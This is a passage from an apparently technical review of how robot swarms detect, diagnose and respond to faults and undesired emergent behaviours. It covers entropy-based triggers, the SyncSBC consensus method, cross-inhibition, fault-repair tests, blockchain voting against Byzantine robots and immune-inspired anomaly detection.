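Without the noise, 336 chickens died in 10,000 steps. Richter tried 648 combinations of limits and noise settings, with 20 runs of each. The best combination cut the deaths to 91. It triggered the noise when e reached 0.2 for both horizontal and vertical position, or 0.3 for heading. Changing only the limit for horizontal position gave these results:

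| Limit for horizontal position | Average deaths in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 114 |
| 0.2 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 215 |
| 0.4 | 312 |
| 0.5 | 341 |
| 0.6 | 351 |

Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.3 lost half the benefit. At 0.5 and above, slightly more chickens died than with no control, because the noise could also kill them. In one uncontrolled run, e for horizontal position rose from about 0.25 to 0.6 or more as a cluster formed, so a high limit probably delayed the noise until the chickens were already crowded. The fall from 336 to 91 is strong evidence that a well-chosen trigger can work in this simulation. But Richter needed thousands of runs to find the limit, and a different cage or flock might need a different limit.

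Richter points out that different arrangements can also produce the same value. Suppose 20 chickens stand in column 15 of the grid and 20 in column 16. Each column holds half the flock, so H is 1 bit and e is about 0.80. If the two groups stand in columns 1 and 30 instead, e is still about 0.80, because the formula uses each column's share of the flock but not its position. A monitor that relied on e could misclassify a fragmented swarm as a single cluster.

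Richter argued that such arrangements hardly ever arose in the simulation, because wounded chickens attracted the others. To check, Richter divided the grid into nine large squares and used the density of the most crowded one instead of entropy. A controller that learned its own responses eventually had fewer deaths with entropy than with density, although the difference was less clear early in the learning. The ambiguity therefore did little harm here, but it could matter much more in a swarm that often splits into groups.

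These tests used a central observer. Richter limited it to what a simple camera above the cage could record, which included every bird's position but not the birds' internal energy levels. A swarm in a large building or outdoors may have no such camera, so its robots would have to recognise the group's behaviour from their own sensors.

### Recognising the pattern from inside the swarm

*SyncSBC* (Raveendra, Mattson and Brown, 2026) presents a way for robots to detect specified group behaviours without a central observer. Each robot has one sensor, which measures the distance to whatever is straight ahead. The robots use it to distinguish between circling, aggregation and dispersal, then agree on the answer by exchanging messages with neighbours.

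Each robot first classifies the behaviour locally, by passing its recent readings to a neural network that returns a probability for each of the three behaviours. All the robots carry the same network. The behaviours can be distinguished because a robot facing into a tight cluster gets a different sequence of readings from one following others round a ring. A longer sequence makes the behaviours easier to tell apart but delays the classification.

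The robot then smooths the probabilities. If p(t) is the network's latest output and P(t) the smoothed value,

P(t) = P(t−1) + α (p(t) − P(t−1))

The constant α sets how quickly the smoothed value changes. If α were 0.2, one mistaken output could shift P by at most 0.2. After a real change, with p going from 0 to 1, P would need four outputs to pass 0.5. Smoothing therefore makes detection slower but more reliable, as did the rule that required three alarms in a row.

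In the next stage, belief formation, the robot turns its probabilities into a yes or no for each behaviour. Raveendra and colleagues compared four methods and found that sample-and-hold worked best, followed by averaging with neighbours. In sample-and-hold, the robot stores an estimate and replaces it only when the smoothed probabilities have moved far enough away from it. The robot commits to a behaviour once its choice is stable.

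To judge these methods, the researchers needed to know when each pattern had really formed. They used thresholds for how scattered the robots were, how much their distances from the centre varied and how fast they moved on average. They set these thresholds to match the moments when a person watching some of the runs judged that the pattern had settled. The learned classifier was therefore judged against a set of threshold triggers that had access to every robot's position.

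The robots reach their conclusions at different times, so the last stage is synchronisation. *SyncSBC* offers two methods. With Boolean gossip, each robot sends its neighbours a 1 if it is ready to accept the behaviour and a 0 if it is not. It combines its own belief bᵢ with the value sⱼ that it receives from a neighbour:

sᵢ = bᵢ AND sⱼ

When a robot combines its own value with one received from a neighbour, the result is 1 only if both values are 1. Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a line, and only neighbours can communicate. A and B have recognised a circle, but C has not. C sends a 0 to B, which passes a 0 to A, and all three wait. Once C has recognised the circle too, the 1s can spread. A counter identifies each round of messages so that robots do not mix old values with new ones. This acts as a barrier, a waiting step that robots leave only when all of them have reported that they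 are ready.

An alternative to Boolean gossip is a shared record for each behaviour, which lists the robots that have recognised it. A robot may change the list only when it holds a token or when no other robot does. When neighbours have different versions, they keep the one with the highest version number. The robots accept the behaviour when all robots in the neighbourhood agree and none still holds the token. This method needs fewer messages than Boolean gossip but is usually slower.

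*SyncSBC* reduces radio traffic further by having robots transmit only when they have something new to report. A robot sends a message when Eᵢ ≥ σnᵢ, where Eᵢ is the change in its own estimate, nᵢ is its total disagreement with its neighbours, and σ is a constant that the designer sets.

### How well SyncSBC worked

Raveendra and colleagues trained the network on data from eight simulated robots. They recorded each robot's distance readings after the swarm had settled into one of the three behaviours, and labelled every stretch of readings with that behaviour. The best of six network types was more than 95 per cent accurate on readings kept out of the training.

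That figure applies to easy conditions. The training and test readings came from different parts of the same recordings, and all of them showed settled patterns. The figure does not measure accuracy while a swarm is changing from one pattern to another, when accuracy would matter most.

The researchers then measured the synchronisation delay, the time between the first robot and the last accepting the correct behaviour. In simulation it averaged under 1 second, compared with more than 10 seconds for methods of reaching agreement without synchronising. On eight real robots it was under 3 seconds, compared with more than 15. These delays do not include the time the first robot takes to recognise the behaviour, so even a perfectly synchronised swarm could raise the alarm late.

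The real robots also had to change their own behaviour. They started in a circle, switched to aggregation once they agreed that they were circling, and switched to dispersal once they agreed that they had aggregated. Each method had a separate run from the same starting positions.

| Method | Delay, circling to aggregation | Delay, aggregation to dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-and-hold alone | 18.0 s | 26.0 s |
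| With Boolean gossip | 0.09 s | 0.09 s |
| With the shared record | 2.0 s | 0.0 s |

Without synchronisation, some robots started the next program while others were still running the old one. This disturbed the pattern the remaining robots were trying to recognise, and the errors built up with each switch. The difference between 18 seconds and a tenth of a second is large enough to be convincing even with so few runs, but the difference between the two synchronised methods is less certain.

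Raveendra and colleagues also tested whether robots could detect that their own behaviour differed from the rest of the swarm's. Each robot estimates how likely it is to be anomalous, and this estimate rises when it keeps rejecting a behaviour that the others accept. In one scenario, the researchers halted one of the eight robots while the rest dispersed, and the halted robot's estimate rose over time. In the other, they gave two robots different programs from the majority, and both robots' estimates stayed high.

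The two scenarios show that the signal exists, but they give no rate of false alarms or missed faults. The test also depends on most of the swarm behaving correctly. If most robots behaved wrongly, the few that behaved correctly would flag themselves. And if healthy robots all jammed together and all recognised the cluster, none of them would differ from the rest.

For an undesired emergent behaviour of that kind, the designer would have to use the agreed label instead. A monitor could raise an alarm if the robots agreed that they had aggregated when their task was to spread out. This is again a threshold trigger, but it uses the agreed behaviour in place of a count. It would need a time limit so that brief clusters did not set it off. Raveendra and colleagues did not test such an alarm.

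### What SyncSBC assumes

The most important assumption is that the network stays connected, so that a message can travel from any robot to any other, directly or through other robots. In the simulations of aggregation, the robots sometimes formed several groups out of range of each other, and the shared record took longer to synchronise. Boolean gossip worked better during aggregation but required more messages.

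A lasting split would be worse than a delay, because robots in one group would receive no 0s from the other. Each group could then reach its own agreement and act on it. The method is least dependable when the swarm has fragmented, which is one of the failures a designer would most want to detect. A separate check could help, such as an alarm that goes off when a robot has not heard from some members of the swarm for a set time.

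In simulations with 5, 8 and 16 robots, a longer communication range reduced the delay because each robot could reach more neighbours at once. With the shared record and a fixed range of 0.8 metres, larger swarms synchronised better because the robots were more densely connected. Boolean gossip needed more messages as the swarm grew. Sixteen robots is twice the number in the training data but far fewer than the hundreds some designers have in mind.

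Boolean gossip also assumes that every robot will eventually recognise the behaviour. Under the AND rule, one robot with a broken distance sensor could keep sending 0s and delay all the others. A working system would need a limit on how long the swarm waits for a robot that disagrees.

Finally, the list of behaviours is fixed. The network's three probabilities always add up to 1, so it cannot output "none of these", and it would classify a jam at a doorway as some mixture of circling, aggregation and dispersal. For the robots to recognise that jam, a designer would have to add it to the list, simulate it many times, and retrain the network on what each robot's sensor recorded.

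## What can a swarm do about a behaviour it recognises?

Once a monitor recognises a known behaviour, the swarm can start a response its designers planned. Some responses disturb the swarm far more than others. Designers can build in a better rule before deployment, so that the behaviour rarely arises, or they can change a setting while every robot keeps working. The robots can also ignore a suspect neighbour, repair it, lead it away, or remove it from the swarm. More drastic responses do more harm when the monitor has identified the wrong robot.

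### Designing out a deadlock

A swarm can deadlock over a decision, such as whether to choose site X or site Y. Suppose each robot broadcasts its opinion to nearby robots. Under the simplest rule, direct switching, a robot that hears a different opinion adopts it at once. Under cross-inhibition, the robot drops its own opinion and stays undecided until it hears another, which it adopts. Cross-inhibition comes from honeybees, which send stop signals to bees that advertise a rival nest site, according to AlphaGalileo's *Bee-inspired algorithm helps robot swarms reach consensus*.

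The extra step matters when some robots are stubborn, meaning that they broadcast an opinion but never change it. Let z be the share of the swarm that stubbornly supports X, and suppose that an equal share stubbornly supports Y. Of the whole swarm, let x and y be the shares of ordinary robots that currently favour each site, and u the share that are undecided. If robots meet at random, the lead D = x − y changes at these rates:

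Direct switching: dD/dt = −2zD

Cross-inhibition: dD/dt = (u − z)D

Under direct switching, any lead shrinks if each side has even one stubborn supporter, so the swarm keeps drifting back to a tie. Under cross-inhibition, a lead grows whenever the undecided robots outnumber the stubborn supporters of one side. In a tie, the ordinary robots divide equally between X, Y and undecided. If each side's stubborn supporters make up a fraction z of the swarm, the undecided fraction is therefore u = (1 − 2z)/3. This is larger than z when z is below 0.2, so cross-inhibition can break a tie if stubborn robots make up less than 40 per cent of the swarm in total.

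Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, give the same limit. They tested both rules on 100 Kilobots, small robots that move by vibrating. With 20 stubborn robots, ten on each side, the swarm reached no agreement within an hour under direct switching, but under cross-inhibition it soon chose a side and kept to it. Direct switching was unstable even with four stubborn robots. With 30, the swarm was unstable under cross-inhibition too, and the majority changed sides more than once in an hour. The 40 per cent limit describes a very large swarm. The practical limit is lower for 100 robots, because chance swings can carry the group from one choice to the other.

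*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more than two options and to other disturbances, such as robots that sometimes rely on their own observations instead of the group's. Direct switching reliably found the best option without these disturbances, but often deadlocked with them. Cross-inhibition was faster and gave clearer majorities under a wide range of disturbances.

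Cross-inhibition can make the swarm less accurate. Reina and colleagues found that when the sites differ in quality, it can lock the swarm into the worse one. A weighted form of direct switching, in which robots advertise better sites more often, can reverse a wrong choice, although its majorities are slim when the sites are similar. In *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making*, March-Pons, Pastor Satorras and Miguel López (2025) changed how strongly robots respond to inhibition and found that faster agreement again came with more wrong choices. In the 2026 study, however, a moderate amount of unreliable information made cross-inhibition more accurate by keeping the swarm from settling on the worse option. Cross-inhibition suits tasks in which indecision is worse than choosing the second-best option. Unlike the other responses, it doesn't require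 robots to work out which of their neighbours are stubborn.

### Changing a setting

An operator can change the number of robots during a mission. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, simulated robots that wander over a floor of black and white tiles and pool their estimates of how much of it is white. Twelve robots produced poor estimates in an arena of 15.4 square metres, but the error fell towards zero as honest robots were added to bring the total to 30. Extra honest robots also helped when a third of the original swarm was sending false estimates. Adding robots to a congested swarm would make it perform worse, so the operator has to know why the swarm is doing badly before deciding whether to add or withdraw robots.

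Spacing is another such setting. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, simulated a flock of 40 small robots, each trying to keep a set distance from its neighbours. When every robot could sense all the others within range, the flock was orderly only if that distance was between about 10.5 and 12 centimetres. When robots could recognise only neighbours fully in view, the distance had to be between about 7 and 11.5 centimetres. Robots aren't pulled towards neighbours they can't see, so the group holds together less well, and closer spacing compensates. A designer who picked 12 centimetres from the idealised model would have a disordered flock once the robots relied on cameras, and reducing the spacing to 10 centimetres would probably fix this.

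A new setting can cause trouble if only some robots have adopted it, a problem *SyncSBC* addresses with synchronised switching. The new setting can also be the wrong one. Zakir and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between deciding to change a rule and applying the change, so that the robots or a human supervisor can reject a harmful change. They have not tested this, and the delay would be a problem if the swarm were already heading for a collision.

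### Ignoring a suspect neighbour

In the flock that Shefi and colleagues simulated, each robot adds up a force from every neighbour it can see. For a neighbour at distance r, the force along the line between them is

f = (r − r_d) / r²

A positive value pulls the robot towards the neighbour and a negative value pushes it away. A stopped robot falls behind and acts as an anchor, pulling its neighbours back, as partly failed robots did in Bjerknes and Winfield's trials. The obvious response is for the neighbours to ignore its pull but still keep clear of it.

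The robots first have to detect that a neighbour has stopped, which is difficult for a moving robot with only a camera. A stationary neighbour appears to move because the observer is moving, and a healthy neighbour travelling alongside appears to stand still. Shefi and colleagues copied locusts, which march in short bursts with pauses between them. Each robot stops for about 0.6 seconds, watches its neighbours, and then moves for one to two seconds. If a neighbour stays motionless for as long as it is in view during the pause, the robot flags it as possibly faulty.

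Two healthy robots that pause at the same moment will suspect each other of being faulty. When the robots responded to anchoring by ignoring the pull of every suspected robot, these mistakes caused another known behaviour, fragmentation, and the swarm split into groups that travelled in different directions.

Shefi and colleagues fixed this with a random choice. At every time step, a robot treats each suspect as faulty with probability one half and as healthy otherwise. In a swarm of 40 with eight stuck robots, this worked clearly better than always ignoring the pull of suspects or halving the force from them. Judging from the formula, this may be because the random choice halves the pull of a distant suspect on average, as halving the force does, but keeps the full push away from a near one.

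The researchers measured order by averaging the directions in which the healthy robots face, where 1 means they all face the same way and values near 0 mean disorder. With 10 or 20 per cent of robots stuck, swarms of 25, 40 and 60 robots all kept better order with the pauses than without them. The pauses slowed swarms with no failed robots, but swarms that paused largely kept their speed as more robots failed, whereas the ordinary flock slowed sharply.

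The detector settings that caused the fewest false suspicions did not produce the best flocking. Shefi and colleagues ran a fault-free swarm of 40 with 144 combinations of pause and travel times, 50 times each. The combination with the fewest mistakes averaged 0.94 wrongly suspected neighbours per robot, but its order was only 0.63. The combination they chose averaged 1.70, and its order was 0.85. They have no theory yet to explain this. Tuning the detector for accuracy alone would have produced a worse swarm, so the detector and the response need to be tuned together. All these results come from simulations in which the cameras made no measurement errors, and real cameras would probably add more false suspicions.

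### Finding the fault before repairing it

Ignoring a faulty robot leaves it broken, and a swarm in a place people cannot easily reach, such as a collapsed building, may need that robot working again. The right repair depends on the fault, but different faults can look the same from outside. For example, a robot can get stuck against a wall because its sensors have failed, or stop there because its motors have failed, and new sensors would help only in the first case.

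O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, simulated a swarm whose robots diagnose one another. Each robot keeps a list of six yes-or-no facts about itself, such as whether it has neighbours in range and whether it is moving at more than a fifth of its top speed. Its neighbours make the same list by watching it. A robot whose motors have failed still sends them commands, so its own list records movement while its neighbours' lists do not. If the lists disagree in at least 26 of 29 consecutive observations, a neighbour declares a fault.

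The neighbour then drives over, tells the suspect to stop, warns other robots away and runs a series of tests.

| Test, in order | Fault found | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect ignores the message and keeps moving | Software hang | Restart with fresh power |
| The suspect ignores the message and is stationary | Power failure | Restart with fresh power |
| The suspect cannot detect the tester beside it | Complete sensor failure | New sensors |
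| The suspect cannot spin on one or both wheels | Complete motor failure | New motors |
| The suspect curves when told to drive straight | Partial motor failure | New motors |
| The suspect loses sight of the tester during a full turn | Partial sensor failure | New sensors |

The order matters because a robot without power would also fail the motor and sensor tests. After the remedy, the tester checks that it worked by comparing the two lists again. A suspect that passes every test is treated as a false alarm and returns to work. If the fault persists after all the tests, the suspect shuts down, so that it is only an obstacle to the swarm and no longer a possible anchor.

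The tests take time, so the robots store what each fault looked like and share this with one another. When a new fault closely resembles an old one, the tester goes straight to the remedy that worked before. In simulated swarms of 10 to 160 robots, the robots diagnosed 68 to 76 per cent of faults from memory, and 3 to 5 per cent of their attempts to do so failed. A swarm of ten that started with memories from an earlier run diagnosed 93 per cent this way, even though only the new arena had obstacles.

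O'Keeffe and colleagues then had ten robots, one to five of them faulty, move to a beacon. Diagnosis and repair greatly improved the swarm's progress for most faults. However, part of the gain was a side effect of the tester keeping other robots away, which left the rest in a smaller group that moved faster. Some swarms with faults outperformed a healthy one. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the repairs.

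The repairs were also imaginary. O'Keeffe and colleagues knew of no swarm robot that could fit a new motor to another. Lee and Hauert, in *Towards Fault Mitigation in a Robot Swarm Using Neuroevolution*, mention two less ambitious kinds of help. In one, a healthy robot leads a faulty one to a repair station. In the other, healthy robots transfer energy to a robot that is running out of power, an idea taken from the granuloma, a cluster of immune cells that forms around an infection. Sharing energy avoids the need to replace parts, but the helpers lose some energy and working time, and it doesn't help a robot with a full battery and a broken wheel.

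*Anticipating Degradation* objects that such methods wait until a robot has failed. It proposes predicting failures instead, so that a robot can drive itself to a safe area for maintenance while it still works. This suits gradual wear, such as dirt building up on a motor, better than sudden breakdowns.

This kind of diagnosis also helps little when healthy robots interact badly. The two robots stuck at the doorway would pass every test, and O'Keeffe and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot deal with problems in the interaction between robots.

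### Is the faulty robot doing any harm?

A swarm that has correctly diagnosed a fault must still decide whether to act on it. In the beacon task, robots with partial sensor failure sometimes helped the swarm, and repairing them would have removed that benefit. They could see only 60 degrees to either side of their heading, so they did not turn back towards companions behind them. They continued to the beacon and the others followed.

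Lee and Hauert tested several responses to each fault to find the best one. They simulated ten robots carrying boxes to a drop-off zone in a small warehouse, with between one and ten of the robots faulty. In each trial, every faulty robot had the same fault and took the same action from the start, such as leaving the swarm, freezing or no longer picking up boxes. They then compared deliveries with those of a swarm that took no action, on a scale from −0.5 (clearly worse) to 0.5 (clearly better).

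For robots that could move at only half speed, all six actions scored between −0.22 and −0.32, because removing a slow robot from the swarm loses the boxes it would still have delivered. For the other four faults, the scores ran from −0.05 to 0.07, so acting made almost no difference. Removing every robot that a monitor correctly identified as faulty would therefore have harmed this swarm or had little effect.

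The result depends on the task. Each robot in the warehouse worked alone, whereas robots in a flock steer in response to one another. When Shefi and colleagues slowed a fifth of their flock to 30 per cent of normal speed, the others kept better order if they partly ignored the slow robots. Lee and Hauert also describe a harder version of the warehouse task in which four robots carry each box at the speed of the slowest. In that version, a half-speed robot would slow down three healthy ones, and removing it might well help.

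Testing every action against every fault by hand soon becomes impractical, especially when faults occur together. Lee and Hauert therefore plan to evolve a small neural network that chooses an action from a robot's local measurements, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest robot. Selection would favour networks that increase the whole swarm's deliveries, so the robots would not need to identify the fault. They had not yet trained such a network when they wrote. In a doctoral thesis, Oladiran proposes learning by trial and error which recovery strategy suits each situation, and compares this with choosing at random. Strategies found this way are limited by the quality of the simulator in which the swarm learns them.

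### Voting a robot out

A Byzantine robot that sends the swarm false information may have working motors and sensors, so repairing them would not help. Zakir and colleagues let the swarm expel such robots by vote. Their robots had to estimate the share of white tiles on the floor, which was 25 per cent, while the Byzantine robots tried to push the estimate towards zero. The robots maintained a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter because each robot holds a copy. Programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, averaged the estimates and counted the votes.

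The voting system replaces an earlier filter by Strobel and colleagues, which accepted an estimate only if it was within 0.10 of the swarm's current mean. Robots paid a deposit in tokens to submit an estimate and earned tokens only if the filter accepted it, so a robot that kept submitting bad estimates eventually ran out of tokens. The filter worked when crude Byzantine robots, which always reported zero, joined a healthy swarm one after another. It failed when they made up half the swarm at the start, because they pulled the mean down and the filter then rejected estimates from the honest robots that arrived later.

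Anyone can read the limit in the smart contract, and a cleverer attack exploits this. The robot reports a value 0.09 below the current mean, with a little random noise so that its reports differ. The filter accepts every report, and each one lowers the mean.

In a simplified calculation, half the reports come from such robots and every honest robot reports 0.25. The mean falls to 0.205 after one round and settles at 0.16, which is badly wrong, although the filter still accepts the honest reports. If the dishonest share is 60 per cent, the mean drops below 0.15 in the third round. The honest reports are then more than 0.10 from the mean, so the filter rejects them, and the estimate reaches zero two rounds later. Lowering the limit to 0.05 would not stop the attack, since dishonest robots could report 0.04 below the mean, and it would exclude more honest robots.

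In the voting system, each robot examines the others' recent estimates about every eight minutes. It suspects collusion if three or more robots have sent nearly the same value. Otherwise it looks for outliers, using a limit that widens when the estimates are more spread out instead of a single public limit. Once at least half the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, have asked for a vote, every eligible robot submits a list of suspects. The smart contract removes any robot named on at least half of the lists and on no fewer than five.

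Newcomers cannot vote until they have contributed α valid estimates. Zakir and colleagues compared α = 1 with α = 10 in simulated swarms that started with 12 robots, running each condition ten times. The Byzantine robots also voted, naming honest robots whose estimates were close to the mean.

In the first experiment, four of the original 12 robots were Byzantine, and three newcomers joined after every removal, each with an even chance of being Byzantine. Against the crude attackers, the longer probation led to fewer removals of honest robots and about as many removals of Byzantine ones. Against the robots that reported 0.09 below the mean, it led to many more removals of Byzantine robots, but honest robots were removed more often than with the crude attackers, with either probation length. About a third of the swarm remained Byzantine, and the estimate stayed within five percentage points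 of the true value.

The second experiment started with a healthy swarm and admitted only Byzantine newcomers. Their share of the swarm peaked at 80 per cent with the longer probation (α = 10) and 100 per cent with the shorter one (α = 1). In the last 15 minutes, when no more robots could join, the swarm with the longer probation brought their share below a third, while the other never recovered. The longer probation made recovery possible because Byzantine robots, even in the majority, cannot expel anyone until they can vote.

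Zakir and colleagues repeated this second experiment with real robots, starting with eight in an arena of one square metre. The number of robots fell in much the same way as in simulation. The researchers ran each of the four combinations of attacker and probation period only once, which is enough to show that the system runs on real hardware but not to estimate how often it expels the wrong robot.

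### When the swarm expels honest robots

The swarm sometimes removed honest robots because their reports looked suspicious. The white tiles lay in two corners of the arena, so an honest robot that had spent its time in one of those corners would report an unusual value. Honest robots that had all found the right answer would report similar values, which could look like collusion. Requiring half the voters to agree gives limited protection against such mistakes. In these tests, every honest robot applied the same method to largely the same shared record, so when one made a mistake, the others probably did too. Zakir and colleagues recommend that robots use different, private methods, which would also make the swarm harder to fool, but they have not tried this.

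Expelling honest robots shrank the swarm and could also stall its blockchain. Only the original robots could add new blocks, and each had to wait for several others to take a turn before adding another. In the second experiment with α = 1, the Byzantine newcomers voted out so many of the original robots that the blockchain could stall. No further votes or updates to the estimate could then go through, so the swarm could no longer expel Byzantine robots.

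The rule for replacing robots added to the danger. In the first experiment, three newcomers replaced each removed robot, and on average 1.5 of them were Byzantine. Even removing a Byzantine robot therefore raised the expected number of Byzantine robots by 0.5, and removing a normal robot by mistake raised it by 1.5. The conditions were deliberately harsh, and an operator could check newcomers or admit fewer of them. But a swarm that replaces its losses automatically should at least slow admissions when it is expelling many robots.

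The system is also vulnerable to a patient attacker, which could send ten honest estimates, gain the right to vote and only then begin to lie. Zakir and colleagues point out that a voting system could assess robots on their whole history, but the version they tested used only recent estimates.

They also suggest milder penalties, such as reducing a robot's voting weight, quarantining it, or expelling it only if the others flag it in several separate rounds. Requiring several rounds would spare an honest robot that was flagged once, if it moved to a more typical part of the floor before the next vote. It would also give an attacker at least another eight minutes to distort the estimate.

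## How can a swarm detect a behaviour nobody anticipated?

Repairing a robot or voting it out requires some description of what it is doing wrong. No such description exists for an unanticipated behaviour, so the monitor has to use anomaly detection, which flags whatever departs from a reference for normal behaviour. The reference can be the behaviour of the other robots, the swarm's past behaviour, or a model of what the robots should be doing, and each choice leaves different behaviours undetected.

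### Why a fixed list of classes fails

*SyncSBC* has no way to answer "none of these", and other networks that choose from a fixed list share the problem. Such a network typically gives each behaviour a score z, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ), summed over all the classes j

Suppose the classes are circling, aggregation and dispersion, and a familiar pattern scores 6, 5 and 4. The formula converts these scores to probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A jam at a doorway, which resembles none of the three, might score −4, −5 and −6, but it gets the same probabilities because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The probabilities therefore don't show that the jam's scores were low, which was the only sign that it fitted none of the classes.

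A designer could reject any result whose highest probability is below, say, 90 per cent. This would catch the jam, but not a new behaviour that scored −1, −6 and −6, which the network would label as circling with 99 per cent probability. Adding an "other" class does not solve the problem either, because the network would have to learn it from examples, and the designer only has examples of behaviours that somebody has already seen. A better test, which is a form of anomaly detection, measures how far the robots' readings are from anything in the training data and rejects those that are too far away.

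### Comparing robots with one another

The immune system can attack infections it has never encountered and still leave the body's own tissues alone, even when those tissues change during puberty. The cross-regulation model describes mathematically how it might do this. In the model, the body tolerates molecules that are abundant and persistent and attacks those that are neither. *Abnormality Detection in Multiagent Systems Inspired by the Adaptive Immune System* (Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues, 2013) applies the model to simulated robots. Each robot runs its own copy to judge whether its ten nearest neighbours are behaving abnormally.

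*To err is robotic, to tolerate immunological*, by Tarapore, Lima and colleagues, later simplified the model to reduce the computation it needed. In their version, a robot describes each neighbour by six yes-or-no features, written as 1 or 0. The table shows these features for three imaginary robots in a flock.

| Feature | Typical robot | Robot at the edge | Stopped robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a neighbour within 30 cm for most of the last 45 seconds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
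| Had a neighbour 30 to 60 cm away for most of that time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Travelled more than 5% of the distance possible in that time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is moving at more than 5% of top speed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Changed its rate of turn with a neighbour in range | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Changed its rate of turn with no neighbour in range | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The typical robot's pattern is therefore 111110. The observing robot counts how many neighbours show each pattern and creates virtual "presenting cells" in proportion to the count. Two kinds of virtual immune cell attach to them. Effector cells call for an attack, and regulatory cells suppress it. Their numbers, E and R, change at these rates:

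dE/dt = π_E E* − δE

dR/dt = π_R R* − δR

E* and R* are the numbers of active effector and regulatory cells. Only active cells multiply, at rates π_E and π_R, and δ is the death rate. Each presenting cell has room for three immune cells. An effector cell is active only if no regulatory cell shares its presenting cell, and a regulatory cell is active only if it shares its presenting cell with an effector cell. When a pattern is rare, regulatory cells die out and effector cells take over. When it is common, regulatory cells can survive, and if there are enough of them at the start, they eventually outnumber the effector cells.

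The cells also respond to patterns that resemble their own. If two patterns differ in H of the six features, the strength of the response is

θ = e^(−H / 0.9)

One difference gives 0.33 and five give 0.004. The observing robot adds up the effector and regulatory cells separately, weighted by θ, and tolerates the pattern if the regulatory total is larger.

With the settings that Tarapore and colleagues chose, a robot tolerates any pattern shown by at least two neighbours. It also tolerates a pattern shown by only one neighbour if that pattern differs in fewer than two features from one that several neighbours share. Neighbours therefore tolerate the robot at the edge of the flock, which differs from the typical robot in one feature, but flag the stopped robot, which differs in five.

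The robots don't need a description of flocking in advance. If they all switch to dispersing, dispersing becomes the common behaviour and they soon tolerate it.

The immune model itself may not be necessary. Tarapore and colleagues compared it with a plain count, which flags any pattern that too few neighbours show. With six features, the immune model's median performance was only 3.1 per cent higher. With 15 features it was up to 52.8 per cent higher, because healthy robots rarely match one another on all 15, so the plain count flagged many of them. The immune model has this advantage because it tolerates near matches. A plain count with the same tolerance might do as well, but they did not test one.

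### How well the comparison works

In the 2013 tests, 20 simulated robots aggregated, dispersed, flocked or headed for a moving landmark. When all 20 were healthy, they tolerated one another more than 97 per cent of the time on average in all but one run. Tarapore and colleagues then made one robot drive straight on, wander at random, circle or stop. In 14 of the 16 combinations of task and fault, its neighbours flagged it for more than half of a typical run.

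The two exceptions were a robot that wandered in a dispersing swarm and a robot that drove straight in a flock. The swarm's ordinary behaviour hid both faults, because dispersing robots also wander once they are far enough apart, and healthy robots often formed a flock around the one driving straight.

In the run with the most false alarms, eighteen robots had gathered in one cluster and two in another, and the large group flagged the pair. Tarapore and colleagues counted this as a false alarm because neither robot was faulty. But the swarm had split, and a designer who wanted a single cluster would have found the warning useful. Detecting faulty robots is a different task from detecting undesired emergent behaviours, so a false alarm in the first can be a correct detection in the second.

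Flagging robots after a single observation produces many brief false alarms. In the later simulations, a typical run had 15. Requiring the same verdict for 10 consecutive seconds cut this to between zero and one. But detection was slower, with the median time rising from 11.6 to 26.7 seconds for a robot that began to disperse while the others aggregated. In some runs its neighbours never flagged it, and in a quarter of runs it was hemmed in by other robots when it switched to dispersing.

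The robots described above could observe one another without error. In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) simulated 20 e-pucks with noisy sensors that reached only one metre. The robots pooled their observations of each neighbour, judged that neighbour over nine seconds and then spent one second voting on it. Each run had one faulty robot.

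| Fault | Share of time detected, simple tasks | Share of time detected, foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Motor faults, and proximity sensors that give maximum or random readings | 89% | 84% (average includes the fault below) |
| Proximity sensors that never detect anything | 55% | included above |
| Large errors in the sensors that locate other robots | 32% | 1% |

The figure of 1 per cent is less alarming than it looks because the fault hardly changed the foraging robots' behaviour. They did not use the faulty sensors while searching for resources or returning to the nest. In flocking and aggregation, healthy robots moved out of the way of a robot whose proximity sensors detected nothing, which also hid the fault. A method based on observing behaviour can detect only faults that affect behaviour. This limitation is often acceptable, but a hidden fault could become dangerous when the task changes.

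Healthy robots were correctly tolerated between 97 and 99 per cent of the time. If each of 20 healthy robots is wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the time, an average of 0.4 robots are wrongly flagged at any moment. In a swarm where faults are rare, most flags would therefore be false, and expelling every flagged robot would soon remove healthy ones.

Detection was also faster when the robots' clocks were synchronised. It took about 51 seconds on average, compared with 127 seconds when Tarapore and colleagues shifted the clocks by a few seconds at random. CORDIS's *Novel fault-detection technology for environmental monitoring by robot teams*, a summary of an EU-funded project on this kind of detector, reports detection within three minutes in more than 90 per cent of the conditions tested, with false alarms below 2 per cent. Three minutes may be fast enough for surveying a field, but it is far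 too slow to prevent a collision.

The approach has also worked on physical robots. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019) tested seven mobile robots on three tasks, with several types of sensor and motor fault. They found that the robots reliably detected one another's faults even when the swarm changed its behaviour during a run. However, the detection and false alarm percentages above come from simulation.

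Learning from examples of faults can give better results. *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots* (Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers on labelled recordings of healthy and faulty robots. It kept the 2017 study's simulated set-up but replaced the yes-or-no features with measurements such as wheel speed and distance to the nearest neighbour. The classifiers beat the immune-inspired detector in 20 of 28 combinations of task and fault. On most tasks, their average performance also held up as each robot's chance of being faulty rose from 10 to 90 per cent, because they do not treat the majority as normal.

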